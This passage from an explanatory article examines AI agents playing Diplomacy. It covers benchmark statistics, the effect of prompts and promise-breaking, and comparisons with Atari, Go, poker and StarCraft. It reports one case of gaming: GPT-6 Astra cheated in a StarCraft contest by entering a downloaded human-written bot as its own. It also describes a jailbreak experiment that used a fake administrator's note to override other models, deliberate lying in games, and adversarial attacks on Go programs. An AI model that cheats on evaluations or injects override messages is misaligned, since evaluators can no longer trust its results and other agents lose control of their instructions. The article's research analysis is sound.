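The *standard error* measures how far an observed win rate typically falls from the true one. For a true rate *p* and *n* games, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In about 95% of experiments, the observed rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, which gives these margins for an agent with no advantage:

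| Games | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.8 points | ±15.3 points |
| 50 | 4.9 points | ±9.7 points |
| 100 | 3.5 points | ±6.9 points |
| 320 | 2.0 points | ±3.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | ±2.2 points |

By the usual standard, a result counts as significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from 14.3%. Researchers normally also want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *p*₀ = 1/7 and *p*₁ = 0.2, this requires

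*n* = [(1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]² ≈ 320

Over a run of 320 games, an observed win rate above about 18.1% is statistically significant, and an agent with a true win rate of 20% will exceed that threshold in four out of five such runs.

Twenty games provide much less information. An agent with no advantage would win at least four of them, an observed win rate of at least 20%, in nearly a third of such experiments. With so few games, researchers can reliably detect only a large advantage, such as a true win rate of about 40%.

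Comparing two new agents takes even more games, because both results are uncertain. Researchers who test each agent separately against the same opponents need about 680 games per agent to tell 14.3% from 20%. Scoring rules that give partial credit for draws reduce the number of games needed, because scores then vary less from game to game. In the human tournament that included Diplodocus and DORA, the standard errors were 3 to 4 points over 50 games. With that much variation, 100 to 200 games would be enough to distinguish an average score of 20% from an equal share.

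The calculation also assumes that an equally strong agent wins one game in seven, which holds only if it plays all seven countries equally often. In human games, Turkey wins outright twice as often as Italy. Researchers who always give their agent the same country should compare its results with that country's win rate among equally strong players. If the agent's opponents are always six copies of one program, researchers learn only how it does against that program, however many games they run.

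Games with people are slow. USC Viterbi reports that the 24 games between Cicero and human players took 200 hours, so 320 games would take about 2,700 hours at the same rate. Testing language models against each other is cheaper. Duffy and colleagues paid between $15 and $250 for 20 games, depending on the model, or $240 to $4,000 for 320.

### How ordinary language models play

Cicero and DipLLM needed special training for Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues instead built a *harness*, a program that connects an unmodified language model to the game. The harness describes the board in text, passes messages between the players and sends the model's orders to a game engine.

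The description starts with every unit's location and every centre's owner. For each province a player holds, it then lists the neighbouring provinces, the units in them, and the shortest routes to the nearest foreign units and to centres the player doesn't own. The routes account for armies being unable to cross water by themselves. For an Italian army in Venice, for example, the description lists an Austrian fleet one step away in Trieste. The model also receives recent orders and their results, its current goals, its private diary, and its rating of every other player on a five-point scale from enemy to ally.

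The description isn't always right. The paper's example for Venice lists Tyrolia as an uncontrolled supply centre, but Tyrolia has no supply centre. Another example, for a Russian fleet in Sevastopol, omits the neighbouring neutral centre of Rumania from its list of the nearest centres. If these mistakes also occur during games, a model could lose centres by relying on the description.

Before each movement phase in the benchmark games, the models exchange three rounds of private or public messages. Each model then summarises the negotiations, updates its opinions of the others, and records the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them. Finally, it writes its orders. If it takes more than 30 seconds or gives an invalid order, the harness tries again, and if that fails, the unit holds.

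For the main benchmark, the model under test played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, which has 24 billion parameters. Games ended in 1925 at the latest. The model's score was

score = years survived + centres at the end + years left if it won

The published scores imply that years count from 1900. A France that kept its three original centres until 1925 would therefore score 25 + 3 = 28, while one that won with 18 centres in 1915 would score 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. The table compares the results with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers:

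| Model | Chatbot Arena | Diplomacy score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1451 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1420 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1409 | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 1396 | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 1330 | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1316 | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1397 | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 1345 | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1319 | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1329 | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
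| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 1349 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1340 | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. o3 leads Mistral-Small by 10.1 points, well outside the margins of error, and Gemma scored only slightly more than a France that never gained a centre. But it can't rank the top six. o3 leads Llama-3.3-70B by 3.1 points, and the margin of error for that difference is about 4 (assuming the table gives 95% margins, which fits the paper's other statistics).

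Duffy and colleagues report a correlation of 0.65 between Diplomacy results and Arena ratings, and take this as a sign that their framework ranks models sensibly. But with only 12 models, the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.9. Llama-3.3-70B has the lowest Arena rating in the table and came sixth at Diplomacy, ahead of a Qwen model more than three times its size.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and AI companies have since released much stronger ones, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The opponents were also all language models. Duffy and colleagues leave games against people to future work, so the scores don't show how these models would have done against expert players or Cicero.

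### Did friendships hold o3 back?

o3 and Kimi-K2 had almost the same score but very different relationships. The other players viewed o3 much more favourably, even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether o3's friendships slowed it down by making it reluctant to take centres from its allies, so they ran the benchmark again without messages. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1.

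The lead was statistically significant in the silent games (*p* = 0.021) but not in the games with messages (*p* = 0.79). This doesn't show that messages changed the gap between the two models, because the increase in the lead could be due to chance. The increase was about 2.5 points, and the two *p*-values imply a standard error of about 2.8. It is plausible that o3's friendships held it back, but these games provide little evidence for that.

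### Can the models read the board?

A model can negotiate well and still lose because it can't turn its plans into valid orders. Even the models' error rates of 6% to 14% can ruin attacks, because an attack often needs several correct orders. If mistakes are independent, a model with ten units gets all ten orders right 54% of the time at a 6% error rate and 22% of the time at 14%.

Most models also made more mistakes as they gained units, though the increase was slight for o3 and o3-pro. Many of the smaller models ordered their units to hold more than half the time. Part of the difference in scores therefore comes from how well models handle the map and the order notation, not from how well they choose allies or judge when to betray them.

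The harness makes cooperation especially difficult. The paper describes the prompt as listing all legal moves, but according to the published instructions to the model, the list leaves out supports for other powers' units. The model has to work out these supports from the positions of the units. These are the orders that allies need most, so a model could agree to help a neighbour and then break its promise only because it failed to write a valid order.

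Newer models also have trouble understanding the board. Ni and colleagues took 504 movement turns from human games, chose two players in each and replaced their orders with four alternatives, including a random legal set and one in which every unit held. Language models then predicted how each replacement would change the next position. Models fine-tuned for the task became much more accurate when they could see the other players' orders, but models working only from a prompt showed no comparable improvement.

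This suggests that a general model might benefit little from negotiation even if everyone told it the truth about their orders. Duffy and colleagues' harness gives models more help by listing neighbouring provinces and routes. But in both studies, a poor result could come from misreading the board rather than misjudging other players.

### The effect of the prompt

Duffy and colleagues describe their benchmark prompts as minimal, meant to show how the models behave "out-of-the-box". But the prompts tell each model to "Expand aggressively" and avoid holding. They also set control of 18 centres as the goal, adding "Nothing else will do." A model that settles for a draw is therefore disobeying its instructions, although a draw is often a sensible result in ordinary Diplomacy.

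Stronger wording had a large effect. The researchers wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts, the last of which included the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE". Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% with the original prompt to 24.1% with the last one. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten with the last prompt, up from three before. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time.

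If rewriting one model's instructions can triple its wins, a low score doesn't show that the model can't play well. Using the same prompt for every model makes the comparison fairer, but a different prompt could still change the ranking. Duffy and colleagues found that smaller models were especially responsive to better prompts. A benchmark could instead let developers write the prompts for their own models, but its scores would then partly measure the developers' skill, as they do in Softmax's league.

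Models may also score higher because of what they have read about the game. Duffy and colleagues call Diplomacy resistant to memorisation because it is so open-ended. Their argument is strong for whole games, since a few turns usually lead to a position that nobody has seen before, but weaker for openings, the map and general strategy, which players have discussed online for decades. They also suggest that the models order units to hold too often because their training data contained little Diplomacy strategy. If so, a model that had read more would score higher without being better at reasoning about other people. Games on an unfamiliar map would help to separate knowledge from reasoning, but Duffy and colleagues used the standard one.

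### Replaying a single turn

Because whole games are expensive, the researchers also developed *Critical State Analysis*. They save an important position, change one thing (such as a line in the prompt), and replay the same turn 30 to 120 times. This uses about one eightieth as much text as playing the same number of games to 1930, and 120 replays can cost less than $10.

They used this method to look for ways to reduce mistakes, with Devstral-Small playing all seven powers. Three changes helped, and all three together worked best:

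- repeating the list of possible orders in a short summary
- explaining support orders and giving 12 examples
- leaving out the orders from earlier turns, which the model tended to copy

Oddly, the lesson on supports mostly improved moves and had little effect on supports.

They also tested persuasion, starting from a position in Spring 1920 in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one round of negotiations to change their minds. The researchers told it to use reason, a sincere apology, lies, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness or a *jailbreak*, a message meant to override another model's instructions. The jailbreak was a fake administrator's note ordering the recipient to obey Turkey. Mistral-Small played the other six powers, and an attempt succeeded if the recipient stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

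The jailbreak succeeded 31% of the time and lies 11%. Lies and apologies worked much better than reason, empathy or fairness. Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models, while GPT-4.1-mini was rarely persuasive without the jailbreak.

These results depend as much on how easily Mistral-Small is persuaded as on how persuasive the other models are, and they don't show whether any power changed its orders. A power that changes its rating of Turkey from "enemy" to "unfriendly" may still attack it. Replaying one position 120 times also can't replace playing 120 different games, because an effect measured precisely in one position may disappear in another.

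Researchers can also study negotiation without playing. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label the tactics in about 4,000 human games. Messages about game moves, rapport and reassurance were the best predictors of success, both from turn to turn and at the end of the game. This doesn't prove that the messages caused the success, since a player who is already doing well may find it easier to reassure others. Language models' tactics differed from people's, but less so after fine-tuning. The study didn't test whether this change helped the models win.

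### What broken promises reveal

Since language models put their promises in writing, a Diplomacy game also produces a record of whether they keep their word. Duffy and colleagues checked this for four models, each playing France in eight games. GPT-4o picked out the promises, and a second copy of it compared them with the next set of orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35.2% of its promises on average and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, the lowest and highest rates of the four. The rate depended heavily on what they had promised:

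| Promise broken | Qwen3 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 25.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| Not to attack, or to protect | 34.1% | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| To join an attack | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| To support a unit | 74.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

The researchers interpret this as "an emergent understanding of strategic cost", meaning that models keep the promises that restrict them little and break the ones that restrict them most. There are simpler explanations. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it has to write an exact order, which the harness doesn't list if the supported unit belongs to another player. The second judge also counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that tried to help but got the order wrong could be counted as betraying its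 ally.

The definition of a promise was also broad. Under the judge's instructions, phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." counted as promises, so France could propose a joint attack, drop the idea after the other player refused, and still be recorded as breaking a promise. Conditional promises counted too, and the instructions didn't cover cases where the other player failed to meet the condition.

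As a check, the researchers had three judges, all GPT-4o with different randomness settings, assess the same 50 messages. The judges agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance, and because they were the same model, they could easily share the same mistakes. Softmax's league avoids this problem by letting players attach pledges that a program can check, such as a promise to stay out of a particular province. The program can establish that a player broke a pledge, but it can't determine the reason.

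Comparisons between models also depend on the kinds of promises they make. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were to join attacks, while only about 5% of Mistral-Small's were. By my calculation from the published rates, Mistral-Small broke about 46% of its promises overall, 5 points less than Kimi-K2. If each model had made the four kinds of promises in equal numbers, these two would have broken 52% and 53%. Gemini-2.5-Flash would still have been the most reliable, at 39%.

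Breaking more promises didn't reliably bring these models higher scores. Kimi-K2 broke far more promises than Gemini-2.5-Flash, but their scores of 40.6 and 39.5 were well within the margins. Mistral-Small also broke more promises than Gemini-2.5-Flash, and it scored only 31.1. Every's earlier *AI Diplomacy*, the June 2025 article in which Duffy introduced public games among 18 models, credits the most successful models in its subtitle with learning to lie and betray.

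### Does lying in a game predict lying elsewhere?

Duffy built the games partly to find out which models people could trust. The argument for using Diplomacy this way is that it puts honesty in conflict with a goal, as real work sometimes does. A model negotiating a contract for a company might also gain by making a false promise. Questionnaires about honesty don't create that conflict, and a model may have learned the right answers.

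The argument against treating lies in Diplomacy as evidence of general dishonesty is that the rules allow lying and the players expect it. People don't generally assume that someone who betrays an ally in the game would also cheat a colleague. The prompts make lies harder to interpret by telling the models that anything short of 18 supply centres is a failure. A model that lies under those instructions may be doing what it thinks the user wants, and one that refuses to lie may have misunderstood the game.

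In the simple games that Shi and colleagues used, each model's honesty varied so much from one game to another that its record in Diplomacy is unlikely to be a good guide to how it behaves at work. To test this properly, researchers would need to measure the same models in both Diplomacy and realistic tasks, then check whether those that lied more in one also lied more in the other.

A game can give better evidence of how well a model can deceive. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had AI models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team has to mislead everyone else. The models carried out elaborate schemes together and bluffed inventively, though they still had weaknesses in long-term strategy. The matches show that the models can coordinate a deception when a task calls for it. They reveal little about whether the models would choose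 to deceive without being told to, because the game assigns some players to the evil team.

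## How Diplomacy compares with Atari, Go, poker and StarCraft

Researchers had already tested AI on many other games when Paquette and colleagues added Diplomacy in 2019. The table compares Diplomacy with four of the best known, in the versions researchers usually choose: single-player Atari games, Go on the full board, no-limit Texas hold'em, and StarCraft II with one player on each side. The last row shows whether self-play, without data from human games, was enough to produce programs as good as the best human players.

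| | Atari | Go | Poker | StarCraft | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 1 | 2 | 2 or 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Chance | None, unless researchers add it | None | Shuffled cards | Very little | None after the draw for countries |
| Hidden information | Little | None | Opponents' cards | Units out of sight | Only private messages |
| Simultaneous moves | No other players | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Actions per turn | Up to 18 | Up to 362 | Fold, call or raise by any amount | No turns, but billions of possible commands | Often millions for each power |
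| Real time | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Does cooperation pay? | No other players | No | The rules forbid it | No | Yes, for a while |
| Language | None | None | None | None | Central, except in no-press games |
| Was self-play enough? | Doesn't apply | Yes | Yes | No | Yes with two players, no with seven |

Like Diplomacy, StarCraft has simultaneous decisions and an enormous choice of actions, and six-player poker has several opponents. Of these games, only Diplomacy lets two rivals openly help each other and both benefit.

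### Atari

Atari games test whether a program can learn to act from what it sees on a screen. The standard research software has more than 100 games made for the Atari 2600 console. According to *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), its joystick has three horizontal and three vertical settings, and the player either fires or doesn't, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 actions. The difficulty is in seeing and timing. In the shooting game *Assault*, an enemy shot can hit the player about a fifth of a second after it appears.

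DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learned dozens of these games in the mid-2010s from the screen and the score alone. It estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and corrects the estimate as it plays:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward the program has just received, *s*′ is the next state, γ discounts later rewards and α sets the size of the correction. The maximum is over all the actions *a*′ available in the next state. In *Breakout*, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the program values a move to the left at 2 points. The move earns 1 point, and the best action after it has an estimated value of 4. If γ is 0.9, the reward plus the discounted value of that next action is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. If α is 0.1, the program moves its estimate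 a tenth of the way from 2 to 4.6, which gives 2.26.

In Diplomacy, a program can't find the maximum by checking every action, because a power often has millions. The rule also assumes a fixed environment, which is a worse problem. In *Breakout*, the same action in the same state always has the same result, but in Diplomacy the result also depends on six other players. If they are learning too, a correct estimate can become wrong even for the same board position.

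Actor-critic methods avoid the first problem because the policy picks an action without comparing all the possible ones. Paquette and colleagues cite the same work for Atari and for the actor-critic method they used in DipNet's self-play. In their tournament, this training didn't make DipNet significantly stronger in a mixed group.

Specialised programs still lead at Atari in late 2026. Fu and colleagues tested general models that can read images, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 20 games. Each run covered 30 seconds of play, or 300 actions, and the game paused while the model was processing. Public agents trained on a single game were available for 16 of the games, and they ranked first in 14. The general models often misjudged which way an object was moving. When given a long record of earlier play, they sometimes repeated the same series of actions whatever appeared on the screen.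 The test didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Go

Go has one opponent, nothing hidden and no chance, but far too many continuations for a program to search them all. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned from human games before it played against itself. Its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, used self-play alone and repeated this cycle:

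1. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A tree search uses these suggestions to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays games against itself using the moves from the search.
4. The network learns to predict those moves and the winners of the games.

Ordinary tree search is unsound in Diplomacy because players choose their orders simultaneously. Bakhtin and colleagues describe DORA as similar to AlphaZero, but with an equilibrium-finding method instead of tree search. This change was enough for two-player Diplomacy but not for the seven-player game.

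AlphaGo's most famous move also shows why unusual play is less risky in Go than in Diplomacy. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that "move 37" of the second game astonished the commentators, and that AlphaGo's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. The move didn't need anyone's cooperation, whereas in Diplomacy an ally who doesn't understand an order may fail to support it. Diplodocus therefore models other players as making unusual moves very rarely, although its own piKL penalty is small enough that it can still make moves they don't expect.

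People have also learned from Go programs, and according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), human players have improved since AlphaGo by moving away from traditional strategies. A good move in Go is good whoever plays it, but in Diplomacy, a convention that only copies of DORA understand would be of little use to someone playing with six other people.

Strong Go programs still have a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading open-source program, at superhuman settings. The attacker wasn't good at Go, but it won by inducing KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger in time. Human experts can learn this strategy and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

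Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences, and new attackers broke all of them:

- KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was already under way. KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker, but after more training the attacker's win rate went from 0% back up to 92%.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. A newly trained attacker then won 81% of its games against the final defender, with less than 5% of the defender's training compute.
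- They replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different type, a vision transformer. It lost to the same kind of attack.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness in Go programs, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may learn a faulty way of judging positions that those opponents never expose. Self-play was enough to beat the best human Go players, but it didn't produce an unbeatable strategy. The two-player version of DORA had the same kind of weakness.

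Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be a favourable case, since a program can become harder to exploit without giving up any strength. A Diplomacy player has to give up some strength, because an agent that no ally could ever exploit would have to guard all its borders and would lose most of the benefit of an alliance.

KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, but with a handicap of two extra stones, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the handicap at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin still lost the first game badly and said afterwards that winning even one had come to seem difficult.

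### Poker

Poker adds chance and hidden cards. Suppose there is 1 chip in the pot and a player bets 1 more at the end of a hand, holding either unbeatable cards or worthless ones. The opponent can pay 1 to win 2, so calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. The opponent should always fold if the player bluffs less often than that, and always call if the player bluffs more often. In equilibrium, exactly one bet in three is a bluff, and the opponent can't exploit those odds, as in the standoff over Naples and Tunis.

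Poker programs find these odds with methods such as *counterfactual regret minimisation*, which applies regret matching at every decision point and weights each regret by how likely the cards and the other players' choices are to lead to that point. With two players, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium. Programs of this general kind mastered two-player hold'em between 2015 and 2017.

In 2019, Pluribus beat professionals at six-player hold'em. It is the strongest evidence against the view that self-play fails with more than two players, because it learned without human games and no theorem guaranteed that its strategy would be safe against five opponents. Anthony and colleagues call it "a remarkable recent success", but note that poker players often fold early, until only two remain, and that the rules strictly prohibit collusion.

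Folding can simplify poker by leaving few players in a hand. As a rough calculation, if each of six players independently stays in with a probability of one in four, three or more will stay in only about 17% of the time. In Diplomacy, an average of nearly three opponents are still on the board even when somebody wins outright.

Poker's ban on collusion probably makes a bigger difference. Two poker players who secretly shared their cards, or avoided betting against each other, could take money from a third. They would have the same advantage as two allies in Matching, the game where players who agree split the prize. Because this is against the rules, a poker program can treat the other five players as separate opponents, whereas Diplomacy players can support each other openly.

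The reply only partly explains Pluribus's success. All six players are still in when a hand begins, and self-play produced a strategy that beat experts from that starting point. Having more than one opponent is therefore not enough to make self-play fail. Problems seem to start when some players can gain by acting together.

Pluribus also relied on simplifications that suit poker better than Diplomacy. Anthony and colleagues note that it used expert *abstractions*, which group similar situations together, and solved the ends of hands separately. A program can safely treat bets of 100 and 105 chips as the same because they have much the same effect. In Diplomacy, changing one order in a combined attack can make the whole attack fail, so it is hard to tell which sets of orders are really alike.

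Some poker research carried over to Diplomacy. SearchBot and DORA use regret matching to solve each turn, and Noam Brown, who helped create the poker bot Pluribus, co-wrote the Diplodocus paper.

Specialised poker programs have outplayed people for years, and newer tests evaluate general models. In 2026, Google introduced a poker benchmark and a tournament for language models. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* contrasts poker with alliance games, saying that in poker "the challenge isn't about building alliances — it's about quantifying uncertainty."

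### StarCraft

In StarCraft, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. According to *StarCraft bots*, a page about programs for the original game, playing well requires a strategy and a plan for carrying it out, detailed control of many units, scouting, and replanning whenever new information arrives.

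StarCraft II, like Diplomacy, has an enormous action space. A player with 20 units can select any of about a million groups of them (2^20). If the player can send each group to any point on a 100-by-100 grid, there are already about ten billion possible commands. However, StarCraft players can correct a bad command a moment later, while Diplomacy players have to wait for the next turn.

DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league for human players, in StarCraft II in 2019. It first learned to imitate human games. Then a league of agents trained against each other, including some trained only to find weaknesses in the rest. This suits a two-sided game, where a strategy that holds up against every kind of opponent is safe. In Diplomacy, the agents that Anthony and colleagues trained in a similar way soon stopped improving against human-like opponents.

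AlphaStar and Diplodocus both use a penalty for straying from human play, but for different reasons. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, earlier programs, including AlphaStar, typically used it to learn from fewer games and to guide exploration toward good strategies. In principle, a StarCraft program with unlimited training time could do without it, because a strategy doesn't have to resemble human play to win. Diplodocus needs the penalty to keep to people's conventions, which it wouldn't learn from more self-play.

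As in Atari, general models are well behind specialised programs. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) tested ten language models as players in a text version of the game, and most beat the built-in computer opponent at level 5. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) instead gave each model one hour to write a bot that plays the original StarCraft, then tested five bots per model against bots written by people. GPT-6 Astra came first overall, but its bots won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written ones. The best bots generally came from models that had spent the hour practising against strong opponents.

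The one-hour limit makes this a test of programming under time pressure as much as of StarCraft. Models can also try to get around the test. In a related contest that October, GPT-6 Astra downloaded Stardust, one of those three strong bots, and entered it in place of its own, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026). McPheeters then restored the model's earlier code.

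### Fixed teams and hidden enemies

Three other games help to separate the effects of cooperation, conventions and lying.

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. OpenAI's program learned it through self-play and beat the world champions in 2019. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that the game is equivalent to a two-player one if teammates share all their information. One player could then control the whole team, just as one Diplomacy player controls several armies and fleets. Teammates win and lose together, so they have no reason to change sides.

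Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which all players get the same score. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, and they use a limited supply of hints to help each other play the cards in the right order. Paquette and colleagues consider it the benchmark most similar to no-press Diplomacy, because players in both games have to communicate through their moves. The important difference, they write, is that Diplomacy's coalitions form and break up during play.

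Studies cited by Bakhtin and colleagues found that agents trained through self-play do badly with human partners even in Hanabi, where all players share a goal. Two copies of a program might learn that a hint about red means "play your newest card", while a person takes it to mean "keep your red cards". The hint then leads to a mistake even though neither player has lied. Unfamiliar conventions can cause trouble without distrust, so distrust can't be the only reason that self-play agents do badly among people in Diplomacy.

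Players lie a lot in Blood on the Clocktower, but the sides are fixed. Everyone learns at the start whether they are good or evil, and the evil players also learn who their teammates are. The good players have to work out who is on their side. Each day everyone votes on whom to execute, and each night the Demon, who leads the evil team, secretly kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon.

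Patel ran 386 games in which copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. Models improved quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, enough to win about 92% of their games.

In one game, an evil player suggested that the Demon, their teammate, accuse them, because "I'm expendable." The good team executed the accused player, and one of its members used a special power to confirm that the player had been evil. The good team therefore trusted the Demon, who went on to win. The sacrifice made sense because the dead player shared in the team's victory. In Diplomacy, an eliminated player scores nothing, so players can't normally expect an ally to make the same offer.

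Players also have to work out different things in the two games. Suppose a good player in a seven-player game of Clocktower knows that two of the other six are evil. The right pair is fixed from the start, and each piece of evidence makes some of the 15 possible pairs more or less likely. In Diplomacy, Germany may have to predict whether France will attack next year before France has decided. France's decision may depend on whether Germany leaves Munich unguarded, so Germany has to influence France as well as predict what it will do.

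Patel's results are easier to interpret than most Diplomacy scores because each game has two fixed teams and one of them wins. But because the teams are fixed, the benchmark can't measure how well a model chooses an ally or judges when to leave one.

### What Diplomacy leaves out

Diplomacy lacks some of the hardest parts of the other games, such as interpreting images. DipNet receives a short list of facts about each of 81 locations (the 75 provinces, plus separate entries for the coasts of three of them), such as which unit is there and who owns it. An Atari program receives a picture of 33,600 pixels (210 × 160) and has to work out which of them show a missile.

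In Diplomacy, every player can also see all the units on the board. A StarCraft program has to infer what the enemy is building out of sight, and a poker program has to account for every hand an opponent might hold.

Diplomacy also doesn't test fast reactions, since a program can't lose by being a tenth of a second late. Players had five minutes per turn in the tournament that included Diplodocus, and a typical human no-press game has about 20 movement turns. The agents in AtariBench make 20 decisions in two seconds, though a Diplomacy decision involves far more thought.

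Diplomacy doesn't test perception or real-time control. This makes alliances easier to study, because a failure is less likely to come from misperceiving the game or reacting slowly. Language models are a partial exception, since they have to read a description of the map and often misunderstand it.

Good opponents, on the other hand, are harder to find for Diplomacy. Atari games have them built in, a Go researcher can download KataGo, and a StarCraft researcher can choose from many human-written bots. A Diplomacy researcher needs six opponents, and strong programs aren't a full substitute for people because they play differently. AlphaGo proved its strength in five games against one man, whereas the Diplodocus tournament needed people to fill 1,200 places and still didn't show whether the best agent was better than the best human.

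### Harder, or hard in a different way?

The usual argument that Diplomacy is harder than the other games starts with its size. Anthony and colleagues estimate the size of its game tree at about 10^900, compared with 10^123 for chess, which has fewer than 100 legal moves per turn. The timing of AI progress also seems to support the argument. Programs reached the top human level in StarCraft, Dota 2 and six-player poker in 2019, but in 2021 the seven-player version of the Diplomacy program DORA still did badly against human-like opponents.

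However, a game's size is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. In the two-player version of Diplomacy, a power can have vastly more actions than a Go player, yet DORA became superhuman at it through self-play. Hanabi is much smaller, but agents trained on it through self-play do badly with human partners.

The dates of AI successes are also weak evidence of which game is harder. Only three years passed between DipNet and Cicero's success against human players, while computer scientists worked on Go for decades before AlphaGo, but mostly without deep neural networks. The achievements also differ, since AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in a match and neither Cicero nor Diplodocus has shown the same superiority over the best Diplomacy players.

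There is better evidence that Diplomacy is hard in a different way from the other games. Diplodocus combines a training cycle like AlphaZero's, equilibrium-finding methods like those used in poker, and a penalty like AlphaStar's. Researchers already had most of these parts, but they had to change the purpose of the human data. Instead of using it to speed up learning, they used it to provide information about partners that self-play couldn't supply.

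The seven-player DORA probably needed more training, so the need to cooperate doesn't fully explain its poor results. The differences between the games also don't imply that people use a separate ability for Diplomacy, since planning, prediction and mixed strategies are useful in several of them.

Researchers could test whether Diplomacy is hard because players must cooperate with rivals by adding cooperation to one of the other games. For example, they could let poker players form open partnerships and break them during a session, or put seven StarCraft players on one map and let them share the view from their units. If agents trained by self-play still did well in games with people, the difficulty would lie in something more specific to Diplomacy, such as its support orders. If they failed as DORA did, the case for the cooperation explanation would be much stronger.
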